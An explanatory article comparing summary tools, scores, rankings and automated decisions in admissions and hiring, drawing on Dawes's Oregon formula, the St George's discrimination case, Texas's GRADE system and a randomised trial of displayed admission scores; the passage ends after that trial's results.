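# Should algorithms summarise applicants or decide between them? Decision support and automated ranking in high-stakes selection

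## Summaries, scores, rankings and decisions: what each gives a reviewer

High-stakes selection means deciding applications that strongly affect a person's life, such as those for a degree place, a job, a visa or asylum. Traditionally, trained staff read each file and decided. Universities, employers and governments now often receive more applications than their staff can read. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, studied 156 employers who screened candidates through one vendor, pymetrics, and counted 2,404 applications per position on average. At 15 minutes each, reading them would take about 600 hours. Many institutions use algorithms to handle the volume. Some use formulas that add up grades and test scores, or statistical models that learn from past decisions. Others use large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text and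 can condense a long file into half a page.

Algorithms can relieve this in two ways. A summary tool condenses or rearranges an applicant's file for a human reviewer without scoring the applicant overall. A scoring system gives each applicant a number, which may determine which files are read first, or which are read at all.

Decision support and automated ranking both change holistic review, in which people judge the whole file, including essays, references and circumstances, without fixed weights. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, describe admissions officers combining figures with their own assessment of an applicant's context, potential and fit with the institution. Much of that judgement draws on individual narrative, or what applicants say in their own words about their history, reasons and circumstances, such as why they had a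 bad year at school or fled a country. Narrative is slow to read and hard to turn into a number, so any design that saves time risks losing it.

### Scarce places and fixed standards

In competitive selection, reviewers have to choose between applicants because places are limited. If a medical school has, say, 100 seats and 3,000 applicants, each offer leaves one fewer seat for everyone else. In an eligibility decision, the reviewer judges each case against a standard. An asylum officer decides whether a person has a well-founded fear of persecution, and the answer doesn't depend on who else applied.

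An eligibility officer can go from summary to file to decision without comparing applicants, but an admissions office has to compare them. If the software doesn't rank the applicants, people must, using whatever information the summary includes. A summary tool in competitive selection should therefore be compared with a ranking that people produce in their heads.

That ordering need not be a single line from best to worst, though. Lee and colleagues note that selective colleges are building a class to meet several competing goals. A score that rates one applicant at a time cannot reflect this, because the tenth excellent oboist is worth less to a college than the first.

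### The range of designs

Designs run from a tidier spreadsheet to a refusal letter that no person has approved.

| Design | What the reviewer sees | Whom nobody reads |
|---|---|---|
| Rearranged data | The applicant's own facts and figures in a fixed layout | Nobody drops out, but essays may stay in an unopened file |
| Written summary | A few paragraphs ahead of the file, or in place of it | Everyone gets some attention, but some only through a paraphrase |
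| Separate scores | Several numbers, such as one for grades and one for the essay | Nobody drops out, unless the office sets a minimum |
| One overall score | A single number beside the file | Nobody drops out, unless the number becomes a threshold |
| Ranked list | Applicants in order of score | Everyone below the point where reading stops |
| Triage | Files sorted into streams that get different amounts of attention | Anyone in a stream with no human reader |
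| Automated decision | Nothing, or a record afterwards | Everyone whose case the system settles |

An automated decision here means an outcome that takes effect without a person judging the case; the law has its own definitions.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, split automation into four stages, which are gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A spreadsheet of grades belongs to the early stages, while an automatic refusal involves all four. Zhao and Wei (2026), in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, use a comparable scale for recruitment software, from extracting and rewriting text up to systems that can contact candidates by themselves. Such scales deserve some suspicion. Jamieson and Skraaning agree with a fellow researcher that these models may not describe how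 people behave in complex systems, and a design that rates low on the scale can still have harsh effects in a busy office.

In the pymetrics system, candidates play online games, and a model turns their play into a score between 0 and 1. Above 0.5 the output is "recommend", and below it "do not recommend". Some employers prefer a red, yellow or green marker, and others five tiers, but each format is based on one overall score. On average, 41.8 per cent of applications fall below the line. Bommasani and colleagues count these as rejections because, with thousands of applications per position, a hiring manager is unlikely to consider them further. When there are that many applications, a recommendation can have the effect of a decision even if no one has programmed the system to reject candidates automatically.

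At the university that Lee and colleagues studied, officers saw a score from 1 to 10 beside each application. They could use it to choose what to read first, but never to advance or eliminate anyone. Practice at many offices probably falls between these two uses. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Cade Massey and Joseph Simmons discuss how to overcome 'algorithm aversion'*, Massey describes graduate schools that rank their applicants, cut a line at some point and then make exceptions. The quality of those exceptions depends on why someone looked below the line. Zhao and Wei observe that in recruitment, even a perfect ranking of the remaining pool can't help a qualified candidate who is no longer in it.

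### What a weighted sum settles in advance

The simplest overall score is a weighted sum:

S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Each x is a mark for one part of the application, and each w sets how much that part counts.

In an invented example, applicant A has marks out of ten of 9 for grades and 3 for a personal essay, while applicant B has 6 for both. If grades carry a weight of 0.7 and the essay 0.3, A scores 6.3 + 0.9 = 7.2 and B scores 6.0. If the weights are 0.4 and 0.6, A scores 3.6 + 1.8 = 5.4 and falls behind B, who still scores 6.0. At equal weights they tie. The applicants' marks are the same throughout, so their order depends only on whether the office gives grades more or less than half the weight.

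When a profile shows that one applicant scored 9 for grades and 3 for the essay, and another scored 6 for both, the reviewer decides how to weigh the two scores. The reviewer can ask why the essay got a 3, and can weigh it differently for someone writing in a third language. But one reviewer may favour grades and another essays, and neither has to write the weights down. A formula at least applies the same weights to everybody, and an office can publish them.

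Weights can also come from a model rather than a committee. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees in the role from random profiles in its database. The employer influences the model mainly by choosing those employees. Even the target of a prediction can contain a weighting. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) used a model that forecast the success of MBA students, defined as equal parts grades, the respect of fellow students, the prestige of the first employer and career progress two years after graduation. That definition is sensible, but a school that cared mostly about grades would want a different one and would get a different list of best applicants.

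A single number can also hide eligibility rules or a penalty for missing information, and Zhao and Wei warn about both. A candidate whose CV doesn't mention a work permit may well have one.

### Summaries carry weights as well

A summary also gives some facts more weight than others, through what it includes and what it puts first. Imagine a file with a sharp fall in second-year grades, a parent's serious illness in the same year and an excellent final project. One summary opens with the grades and another with the illness, and both are accurate. A third leaves out the illness, which has the same effect as giving it a weight of zero in a formula, except that nobody can look the weight up.

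A language model can alter, omit or add information when it summarises. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) starts from this observation and examines how summaries change the framing of their sources. In *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (2025), summaries of several articles were closest to whichever article went in first, and tended to adopt its vocabulary and line of argument. This may not hold for application files, but an office could easily check. If it does, putting the transcript before the personal statement could tilt every summary in an intake towards the transcript.

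### Hours and unopened files

The second invented example is about time. An office has 10,000 files, and each takes 15 minutes to read in full. Under summary-first reading, a reviewer spends 3 minutes on each summary and then opens 3 files in every 10. Under a ranked cut-off, people read only the top 2,000.

| Design | Hours of reading | Files never opened | Applicants about whom no person reads anything |
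|---|---|---|---|
| Full reading | 2,500 | 0 | 0 |
| Summary first | 1,250 (500 on summaries, 750 on files) | 7,000 | 0 |
| Ranked cut-off | 500 | 8,000 | 8,000 |

The cut-off takes by far the least staff time. If its staff had the same 1,250 hours as the summary office, they could read 5,000 files in full, which would leave fewer files unopened than summary-first reading does. The summary office instead has a person spend three minutes on a paraphrase of every applicant's file. Which approach is better depends on how much the paraphrase preserves about the applicant and how reliably the ranking puts the right people in the top half.

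The time saved by summaries also depends on how many full files reviewers go on to open. If they open a share p of the files, each applicant takes an average of 3 + 15p minutes, which is less than the 15 minutes needed for full reading only while p is below 80 per cent. Unless the summaries make the files quicker to read, an office that reads every summary and then every file spends 18 minutes per applicant, or 3,000 hours in all, which is more than it would spend reading the files alone.

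In principle, a ranking that only sets the reading order saves no time, because staff still open every file, which takes 2,500 hours. If they have only 500 hours before the deadline, they won't reach the lower-ranked files, and the ranking becomes the cut-off in the last row even though nobody chose to set one.

### How reviewers respond

These calculations do not account for how the output affects the reviewer's judgement. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other available evidence shows it is wrong. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) draws on earlier research in aviation, medicine and the military, and reports that people are especially prone to skip independent checks of automated advice under heavy mental load. Admissions reviewers face that kind of load in peak season.

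Kyra Wilson, in University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), cites a survey in which 80 per cent of organisations using AI hiring tools said they don't reject applicants without human review. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested how AI recommendations affect such review. They gave 528 online participants a job description and five résumés, four of them from equally qualified men, and four minutes to choose three people to interview. Participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates when they had no AI advice or the advice was even-handed. When simulated recommendations favoured one group, participants favoured it too, up to 90 per cent of the time. Because the four men were equally qualified, following a biased recommendation among them didn't lower the quality of the shortlist, so the experiment measures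 deference more than error.

A summary can sway people without recommending anything. In *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), 278 people rated products after reading a description, then again after an AI summary of customer reviews and after the reviews themselves, in varying order. Whichever source came first anchored their judgement. Summaries had more influence when people read them before the reviews, while the reviews had a similar influence in either position, and only reviews could displace an earlier impression. Participants also tended to underestimate how much the summaries had affected them. The effect may well differ in size between choosing a dog leash for a friend and deciding an asylum claim. The pattern is still awkward for selection, because reading the file before the summary best protects the reviewer's judgement but saves no time.

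People can also trust a formula too little. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to abandon a formula after seeing it make mistakes, even when it predicts better than the person does. Dietvorst and colleagues asked participants to play admissions officers, forecast the results of real MBA students and then bet on either their own forecasts or a model's. The model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.53 with the students' actual results, compared with 0.16 for the participants' forecasts. Yet participants who had seen the model perform were less likely to bet on it than those who had not.

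Later research suggests the aversion is modest and depends on the task. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025) pools 440 effect sizes from experiments with consumers and finds an average aversion of about a fifth of a standard deviation. MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) describes another meta-analysis of 163 studies, which found that people preferred AI only when they thought it was more capable than a human and saw no need for personal treatment. They resisted it in job interviews, where they wanted someone to recognise their particular circumstances.

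Giving reviewers information without a recommendation might keep the benefits of decision support while avoiding deference to it. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tried this with 35 medical providers, who had to decide under time pressure whether simulated trauma patients needed a transfusion or neurosurgery. They made correct decisions more often with a synthesis of the patient's information plus a recommendation than with no AI support, although some of the recommendations were wrong. The synthesis alone brought no significant improvement over no support. However, the two kinds of AI support did not differ significantly from each other, and 35 people are too few to rule out a real difference. The findings may also transfer poorly to admissions, where, unlike in a trauma case, there is often no right answer.

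## Ranking applicants by formula at Oregon, St George's and Texas

The strongest case for ranking applicants comes from psychologists, who have compared formulas with expert judges since the 1950s. Paul Meehl's 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* reviewed studies that compared a formula's predictions with a skilled person's predictions of the same outcome, and the formulas generally did better. In 1971 Robyn Dawes, a psychologist at the University of Oregon, published a test of the idea on his department's graduate admissions.

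### Three numbers against a committee

Dawes's formula was a weighted sum of the applicant's score on the Graduate Record Examination (GRE, a standardised test for US graduate schools), undergraduate grade average, and college's selectivity on a scale from 1 to 6. It did not use essays, references or interviews.

Dawes used teachers' ratings of students as the outcome. In spring 1969, the department's teachers rated 111 students who had entered between 1964 and 1967, on a scale from 1 (dropped out in academic difficulty) to 5 (outstanding). Each student had nearly six raters on average. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) reports how closely several methods correlated with those ratings, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

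| Method | Correlation with later faculty ratings |
|---|---|
| Admissions committee's own ratings | 0.19 |
| Formula built to imitate the committee | 0.25 |
| Formula with weights fitted to students' results, tested on other students | 0.38 |
| Formula with random positive weights, on average | 0.39 |
| Formula with equal weights | 0.48 |

The square of a correlation, which is the share of the variation that a method accounts for, is about 4 per cent for the committee, 14 per cent for the fitted formula and 23 per cent for equal weights. One dean replied to Dawes that twice nothing is nothing. Dawes thought it remarkable that anyone could predict even that much about the careers of bright people aged about 20.

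One reason equal weights beat weights fitted to real results is that fitted weights partly reflect chance patterns in the sample. Dawes advises against fitted weights unless there are at least 15 or 20 people for each input. Exact weights also matter less to overall accuracy than one might expect. If X and Y are unrelated marks on the same scale, the totals X + 2Y and 2X + Y still have a correlation of 0.80. That correlation still allows many individuals to rank differently on the two totals, which is consistent with the earlier example where a change of weights reversed two applicants. The choice of weights can therefore decide the outcome for a particular person while hardly changing how well the ranking predicts on average.

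Dawes argues that the committee did poorly because experts know what to look for but are bad at combining it. Suppose one applicant has a GRE score of 750 and a grade average of 3.3, and another has 680 and 3.7. Few reviewers know how unusual each of those numbers is, or how well each predicts success, so they have little basis for weighing one against the other. They also weigh them differently from one file to the next. A formula that imitated the committee did slightly better than the committee itself because it applied the committee's typical weights every time.

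The well-known Oregon comparison is weaker evidence than its reputation suggests, though. The committee had changed its rating scale, so Dawes could calculate the committee's correlation from only 23 of the 111 students. With so few students, a correlation of 0.19 has a 95 per cent confidence interval from roughly −0.24 to 0.56, which includes every other number in the table. Dawes also describes a University of Illinois study that provides stronger evidence. In that study, 80 graduate students predicted the first-year grades of 90 others from ten measures. Their predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the actual grades, compared with 0.60 for a formula that weighted the measures equally, and none of the 80 beat the formula.

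The formula could also have reduced the Oregon committee's workload. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993) report in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* that a cut-off on the formula could have removed 55 per cent of the applicants the committee considered and then rejected, without removing anyone it accepted. If a committee accepts one applicant in ten, this would spare it from reading about half its files.

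Before the department relied on the cut-off, Dawes tested it on the next year's applicants by deceiving the other members of the committee. They believed they were seeing only applicants above the cut-off, but Dawes had added anyone below it who seemed to have a particular strength that grades and test scores missed. Nobody noticed, and none of the added applicants was rated highly enough to have a chance of admission. Dawes and colleagues explain that for every applicant below the cut-off with a special strength, there was someone above it with a comparable one.

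The department later published a revised formula for potential applicants: the average GRE score plus 100 times the grade average. Anyone below 950 points, the score for a 600 GRE average and a 3.5 grade average, knew not to apply, and everyone else could look up their odds. Publishing the formula told applicants more about how they would be judged than most rejected applicants learn, and it saved those below the cutoff the $25 fee, though some people called it dehumanising.

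### Twenty-five samples

*Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) pooled 17 studies of hiring and admissions, with 25 separate samples. Each study compared a mechanical method, which applies the same rule to everybody's data, with holistic judgement by experts, alone or in a group. The experts had to have at least the information used in the formula, and often they had more. The paper excluded formulas whose makers had picked the inputs after seeing which ones worked.

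A fitted formula predicts more accurately for the people used to build it than for new ones, so the meta-analysis corrects its figures for this difference. The main estimate suits an office that keeps refining its weights as results come in. The strictest estimate is for an office that fits the weights once and applies them to the next intake.

| Outcome | Samples | Formula, main estimate | Formula, strictest estimate | Experts |
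|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 9 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Job advancement | 5 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Job training | 2 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Grades | 6 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Other academic outcomes | 3 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The formulas' advantage over experts is large for job performance and moderate for grades, but it almost disappears for the other academic outcomes, which include faculty ratings, final exams and finishing the degree. That row includes Dawes's study and a 1964 study of 38 students, in which faculty judgement reached 0.74 against the formula's 0.54. The experts' average is based on only 161 students, so the 1964 study moves it a lot. The row is therefore weak evidence on whether experts match formulas for these outcomes.

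*Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, a broader meta-analysis published in 2000 by Grove, Zald and colleagues, covered predictions of human health and behaviour. Formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate than human judgement on average, and substantially more accurate in between a third and a half of the studies. Meijer, Neumann and colleagues (2020) write that in selection, mechanical combination matches or outperforms holistic combination, yet practitioners seldom use it. Equal accuracy is enough reason for an overloaded office to use a formula, because it takes seconds and frees weeks of the committee's time for other work.

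Kuncel and colleagues doubt that many institutions will let a formula make the whole decision, and suggest two compromises. Experts could start from the formula's score, make limited adjustments and write down their reasons, or several raters could judge each applicant and average their ratings. Dawes and colleagues report that in the few settings where researchers had tried the first approach, people who could adjust a formula's output did worse than the formula alone. In one experiment, participants had to pick baseball's most valuable player and knew a simple rule that was right 70 per cent of the time. Those who knew more about baseball did worse than those who knew less, apparently because they followed the rule less often.

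### Nobody knows how the rejected would have done

All the Oregon correlations come from applicants the committee admitted. Those who went elsewhere or gave up did no work at Oregon that anyone could rate. Their absence distorts the correlations among those who were admitted.

If a committee admits only people it rates highly, its ratings of the admitted students will all be similar, and similar numbers can't predict differences well. Let ρ be the correlation between the committee's ratings and success among all applicants, and u the spread of ratings among admitted students divided by the spread among applicants. Under standard assumptions, the correlation among the admitted students is

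r = ρu / √(1 − ρ² + ρ²u²).

If a committee's ratings correlate at 0.40 with later performance across all applicants, and selection halves the spread of those ratings, the correlation among admitted students falls to about 0.21. Oregon's 0.19 could therefore come from a committee that judged its applicants twice as well as that figure suggests. The formula's correlation shrinks too, but probably by less, because the committee didn't select on the formula directly.

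There is also a distortion in the other direction, because a committee tends to admit people with low test scores only when they have some other strength. Among admitted students, low scorers therefore tend to have hidden strengths, which makes the scores look less useful than they would be across all applicants. Dawes mentions both problems, but the Oregon data can't show which was bigger.

Kuncel and colleagues had too little data to correct for this, and argue that corrections would only widen the formula's lead. Their argument is right for errors in measuring the outcome, which lower both correlations in the same proportion. It may be wrong where the experts' ratings decided who got in, because the experts' correlation would then need the larger correction. This objection applies less to the Illinois result, because the 80 judges there had not selected the students whose grades they were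 predicting.

The evidence for the 55 per cent cut-off has a different weakness. It shows that the formula rarely disagreed with the committee about weak applicants, but not whether those applicants would have failed. The covert test has the same limit, since it also used the committee's ratings as the standard. If the committee was wrong to turn away a certain kind of student, the cut-off was wrong about the same people. There is good evidence that the cut-off can save a committee from reading files it would reject anyway, but not that those rejections were right.

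### Narrow goals and human inputs

Most of this research tests predictions of grades or ratings within a few years. Dawes admits that a department would rather predict something like professional fulfilment, which nobody could measure for at least 20 years. He replies in the 1979 paper that distant outcomes are harder for everyone to predict, and that critics had had 25 years to find a long-range outcome that experts predict better than formulas, without finding one. This is a fair answer to the claim that committees predict careers better, but it doesn't help an office whose aim isn't prediction, such as one that wants to admit a class with varied interests or give weight to hardship.

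The inputs are also open to dispute. Kim et al. (2025) report that most programmes at leading US research universities dropped their test requirements during the pandemic. The University of Michigan stopped using the GRE for any admission decision from autumn 2022. Supporters of such policies argue that the test disproportionately harms applicants from under-represented groups. A department that agrees has to use Dawes's formula with only the two remaining inputs or find a replacement for the GRE.

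That third number could come from a person. Dawes suggests letters of recommendation as one input, and nearly every input in this research involves some human coding. In a study of patients with Hodgkin's disease, doctors scored nine features of each patient's biopsy and also rated the overall severity. The overall ratings didn't predict how long patients survived, but a formula that combined the nine scores did, modestly. Similarly, a reviewer could score the reasons a personal statement gives for a bad year, and a formula could combine that score with the other inputs.

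Many of the formulas in the 2013 meta-analysis also used information that people had gathered, including interviews, written exercises and ratings from assessment centres, where trained staff watch candidates carry out work-like tasks. The evidence for formulas is therefore largely about how to combine information once people have gathered it. A ranking that includes a human mark for every essay takes in some of the applicant's own account, but the office still has to read every essay. Formulas save the most reading when they use only numbers that already exist, as Oregon's did.

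### St George's automates its selectors

In the 1970s Geoffrey Franglen, vice-dean of St George's Hospital Medical School in London, began writing a program to do the school's first screening of applicants. St George's rejected about three-quarters of applicants on their written forms alone and made offers to about 70 per cent of those it interviewed, so most people's chances depended on that screening. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, Franglen wanted to save time and remove inconsistencies between assessors.

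Franglen studied how the assessors graded forms and adjusted the program until it graded them the same way. In 1979 the school had the program and the assessors grade the same applicants. *A Blot on the Profession*, a 1988 editorial by Lowry and Macpherson in the British Medical Journal, reports a correlation of 90 to 95 per cent between the two, while IEEE Spectrum describes the same figure as the share of cases in which they agreed. By 1982 the program was doing all the initial selection.

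The national application form didn't ask about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. Higher scores were worse, and IEEE Spectrum reports that a non-European name could add 15 points and being a woman added 3 on average. *A racist episode* (Collier, 2020) describes how, in November 1986, Joe Collier, then a senior lecturer at the school, found an administrator, William Evans, processing applications. At Collier's request, Evans entered one applicant as a white man, and the score was 19, which meant an interview. Evans then entered the same applicant as a non-Caucasian woman, and the score rose to 37, which meant rejection. The 18-point difference equals the two penalties combined.

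Collier and a colleague, Aggrey Burke, reported the school to the Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that then enforced Britain's race discrimination law. In a February 1988 report, the Commission found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination. Women and applicants with non-European names were less likely to get an interview, regardless of their academic record, and as many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have missed one solely because of their sex or name. Hansard's *St George's Medical School* (1988) records a minister telling Parliament that the school accepted the finding and had changed its procedures. The school also offered places to three people it had rejected.

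Lowry and Macpherson stress that the program introduced no new bias and only reflected what the selectors already did. Its 90 to 95 per cent match with the panel makes this largely plausible, though the program could still have been somewhat harsher or milder. It certainly treated applicants more uniformly. Assessors differ in their prejudices, so under the old system an applicant might have been lucky enough to get a fair one, and the program removed that chance.

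The program also made the discrimination provable, because an investigator can read a 15-point penalty in a program, unlike one that exists only in an assessor's head. At St George's, 12 per cent of students had non-European names, compared with 5 per cent at Westminster Medical School. Lowry and Macpherson found this worrying because it raised the question of what other schools were doing.

However, someone still has to examine the program. A senior committee reviewed it before the school adopted it and saw nothing wrong. Evans raised the problem internally in 1984, and a manager told him to keep it confidential. When Collier asked the Dean about the handwritten scores on candidates' forms, which interviewers could see, the Dean answered that Collier wouldn't understand the program. Two of the Commission's recommendations address this: everyone who takes part in selection should find out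 what the program contains, and no one should have sole charge of any stage.

### GRADE at the University of Texas

Computer scientists at the University of Texas at Austin later used machine learning to do much the same thing as Franglen. Applications for the university's computer science PhD rose from about 250 in 2000 to nearly 650 in 2012. At least two faculty members read each file in full, taking 10 to 30 minutes each time, and borderline cases could have five readers. In *GRADE*, Waters and Miikkulainen (2013) put the total at about 1,400 reviews and 700 hours. They built a system called GRADE (Graduate Admissions Evaluator), which the department tried out in 2012 and adopted in 2013.

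GRADE was trained on past applicants' files, each labelled with whether the committee had admitted the person. It estimated the probability that the committee would admit a new applicant. It did not use data on how admitted students later performed.

The inputs included test scores, grades, research area, preferred supervisor, letters of recommendation and previous universities. GRADE represented each university in two ways. Faculty members sorted institutions into "elite", "good" and "other", and the system also used the record of earlier applicants from the same place. Its estimate of a university's admission rate was

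(α + admitted) / (α + β + admitted + rejected),

where α and β set a starting guess for universities with little or no history. With invented values of 1 and 9, the starting guess is 10 per cent. A university with 20 admissions from 40 applicants then gets 21/50, or 42 per cent, and one with none from 2 gets 1/12, or about 8 per cent. GRADE turned this into a score on a different scale, but the principle is the same: each applicant began with credit or debt from decisions about other people.

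The software pooled all the words in an applicant's recommendation letters, ignored their order and condensed them into 50 numbers. Inside Higher Ed (2020) reports that "best", "award" and "research" predicted admission, while "good", "class" and "programming" predicted rejection. Waters and Miikkulainen treated the statements of purpose in the same way, found that they didn't improve the predictions and left them out, so the one document in which applicants explained themselves had no effect on the score. The committee may never have paid much attention to these statements, or it may have responded to something that a method ignoring word order can't capture. GRADE also had no data on publications, awards or the identity of the letter writers, so the department told reviewers to look out for those themselves.

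The model was a logistic regression, which takes a weighted sum of the inputs and converts it into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−S)).

Training set the weights to reproduce past decisions as closely as possible. A penalty on large weights pushed most of them to exactly zero, so only 58 of the 427 possible features had a nonzero weight. Another method did nearly as well, but the designers preferred this one because people could inspect its weights.

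Reviewers received a score for each applicant, on the same 0 to 5 scale they used, and a note of the applicant's main strengths and weaknesses. They could quickly confirm the highest and lowest scores and spend their time on the applicants in the middle. Waters and Miikkulainen report that full reviews per applicant fell by 71 per cent and total reading time by at least 74 per cent, which would cut 700 hours to about 180. If the department had previously done slightly more than two full reviews per applicant, it now did about 0.6, so at least a third of applicants can't have had one. Somebody still looked at every file, but for applicants with low scores this meant quickly checking a predicted rejection.

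Steve Rolston, who chaired the physics department at the University of Maryland, told Inside Higher Ed that knowing the score would inevitably bias the person checking it. Experiments on automation bias make his worry reasonable, although nobody seems to have measured the effect in Texas. Measuring it would have required some reviewers to read low-scoring files without seeing the score.

### Why Texas dropped it

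The department stopped using GRADE in early 2020, but few outsiders had heard of the system until that December, when its creators gave a talk at Maryland. The Register's *Uni revealed it killed off its PhD-applicant screening AI* (2020) reports that the department announced on Twitter during the talk that it had phased GRADE out because such systems can encode bias. A university spokesperson said instead that changes in data and software had made it too hard to maintain. Both reasons may be true. The bias explanation came a day after a widely shared complaint by Yasmeen Musthafa, a doctoral student in plasma physics, who objected among other things that GRADE discarded the personal statements meant to give marginalised applicants a voice.

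Miikkulainen told The Register that GRADE had not added bias as far as its designers could measure. In a separate experiment, they had included gender and ethnic origin as inputs, and the model gave both a weight of zero. This is some reassurance, since a model of the St George's selectors would be unlikely to do the same. But it shows only that gender and ethnic origin added no useful predictive power once the model had the other inputs. Critics pointed out that the record of a women's college or a historically Black university can carry the same information. The penalty on weights also removes weak effects, so the decisions could have contained a small bias that the model left out. Comparing scores across groups would have been a more direct test, and Manish Raghavan, a computer scientist then at Cornell University, was surprised to find no sign that anyone had done so.

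### Predicting performance or copying choices

Dawes's fitted formula was designed to predict applicants' later performance, while the programs at St George's and Texas were designed to reproduce their admissions committees' past choices. This difference is easy to miss because all three produced a number that looked like a measure of quality.

A ranking that predicts performance favours applicants who are likely to succeed by the institution's own measure. At Oregon that measure was faculty ratings, so if teachers underrated quiet students or women, a formula fitted to those ratings would underrate similar applicants. The formula can still reveal a committee's mistakes. If admitted students from less selective colleges do well, for example, the fitted weight on college selectivity will fall.

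A ranking that copies past choices cannot correct the committee in this way, because it is based only on what the committee did. It reproduces the committee's typical preferences, sensible and illegal alike, even after the members change. It removes some of the noise, and Oregon's model of its committee predicted slightly better than the committee did. But random positive weights did better still, which suggests that the improvement came mostly from consistency rather than the committee's judgment. An office that wants consistency can instead give equal weights to inputs it has chosen in public.

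Copying past decisions remains popular because every past applicant, including those rejected, has a decision on record, whereas only admitted students have results, and those take years. The admissions score in the trial by Lee and colleagues also comes from a model of past decisions. If the office later retrains such a model on decisions people made after seeing its scores, the new training data will partly reflect the model's own earlier output.

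An office could get the missing results by admitting a few applicants from below its line, ideally by lottery, and following how they do. Dawes's covert test could have produced such results, but the committee admitted none of the applicants he had slipped in.

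## A randomised trial of scores in college admissions

Steve Rolston objected that knowing a GRADE score would bias the person checking it. An admissions office can test this by randomising the scores its staff see. Lee and colleagues did so in a real admissions round at an unnamed, highly selective US university. The university received 19,545 applications in its 2022 regular round and admitted 5.44 per cent of them.

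The office already had a tool for deciding which files deserved early attention, but it relied heavily on standardised test scores and stopped being useful when the university made the tests optional during the pandemic. Applications were also rising. The researchers built a replacement, and the office's managers helped plan the experiment because they wanted to know how much the new scores would influence their staff.

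### Two models and one displayed score

The researchers trained two gradient-boosted decision tree models. A decision tree sorts applicants with a series of simple questions, such as whether a grade average is above some level. Boosting adds together the outputs of many small trees, each fitted to the errors of the ones before it. Like GRADE, the models estimated the probability that the office would admit an applicant. Their inputs came from the application form and included grades, courses, activities, essays, intended major, family ties to the university, gender and race. The inputs did not include letters of recommendation, and the researchers deliberately left out SAT and ACT scores.

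The models differed only in their training data. Model 1 learned from the 2020–21 regular round, and Model 2 from that round and the previous year's. In pairs of early-round applicants from 2021–22, one whom the office admitted and one whom it didn't, Model 1 gave the admitted applicant the higher score 80.9 per cent of the time, and Model 2 82.0 per cent. Model 2 was slightly more accurate, but some of its data was older and might have been out of date, so the researchers treated both models as equally defensible.

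Officers saw the result as a decile from 1 to 10, where 10 means the tenth of applicants with the best predicted chance. They used it to guide their reading order, but never as a cut-off.

The two models gave different deciles to 73.2 per cent of applicants. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity, where models that are about equally accurate overall can disagree about individuals because they make mistakes about different people. Ten narrow bands make small disagreements likely, so the figure is less alarming than it sounds. The models' scores were one decile apart for about a third of all applicants and at least two deciles apart for about 41 per cent. The models agreed most often about the strongest and weakest applicants, and least often about those in the middle.

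Disagreement on this scale isn't inevitable. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) built many similarly accurate models to predict which released prisoners in Catalonia would reoffend. The models agreed about individuals much more often than in the theoretical worst case, although they sorted people into only two classes, which makes agreement easier. Singh and Castillo suggest giving each prisoner the lowest risk that any of the models assigns. Giving each applicant the better of their two scores wouldn't solve an admissions office's problem, because the applicants would still be competing for the same places.

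### How the trial isolates the effect of a score

Showing officers deliberately raised or lowered scores would be the most direct test, but it would be unfair to the applicants whose scores went down. Predictive multiplicity let the researchers avoid this. They calculated both models' scores for every applicant in advance, then chose at random, with equal odds, which one the officers saw, without telling them which model had produced it.

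Lee and colleagues call the effect they wanted to measure algorithmic sensitivity:

AS = E[Y(H) − Y(L)]

H is the higher of an applicant's two scores and L is the lower. Y(H) is 1 if the office would admit the applicant when its officers see H, and 0 if it wouldn't. Y(L) is the same for L, and E is the average over all applicants whose two scores differ. If the office would admit 40 per cent of these applicants on the higher score and 30 per cent on the lower, the sensitivity is 0.10, or 10 percentage points. Calculating it doesn't require knowing which applicants deserved a place.

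No one can observe both Y(H) and Y(L) for the same person, because each application gets only one decision. The coin toss makes it possible to estimate the average difference anyway:

1. Set aside the 5,240 applicants with identical scores, since the coin toss changed nothing for them. This leaves 14,305.
2. Divide these into the 7,166 whom Model 1 scored higher and the 7,139 whom Model 2 scored higher.
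3. Within each group, compare the applicants whose higher score the officers saw with those whose lower score they saw. Chance alone separated them, so on average they have similar grades, essays and everything else, and the difference in their admission rates estimates the effect of the displayed score.
4. Average the two differences, weighting each by the size of its group.

The calculation assumes that one applicant's score doesn't affect another's chances. This can't be exactly true when places are limited, but with nearly 20,000 applicants any error is probably small.

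| Applicants | Admitted, higher score shown | Admitted, lower score shown | Difference in percentage points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 scored them higher | 4.48% | 4.20% | +0.29 | 0.48 |
| Model 2 scored them higher | 4.27% | 3.71% | +0.56 | 0.46 |
| Both groups | 4.38% | 3.96% | +0.42 | 0.33 |

Showing the higher score raised the admission rate by an estimated 0.42 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.33. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to 1.1 points, so the true effect could well be zero.

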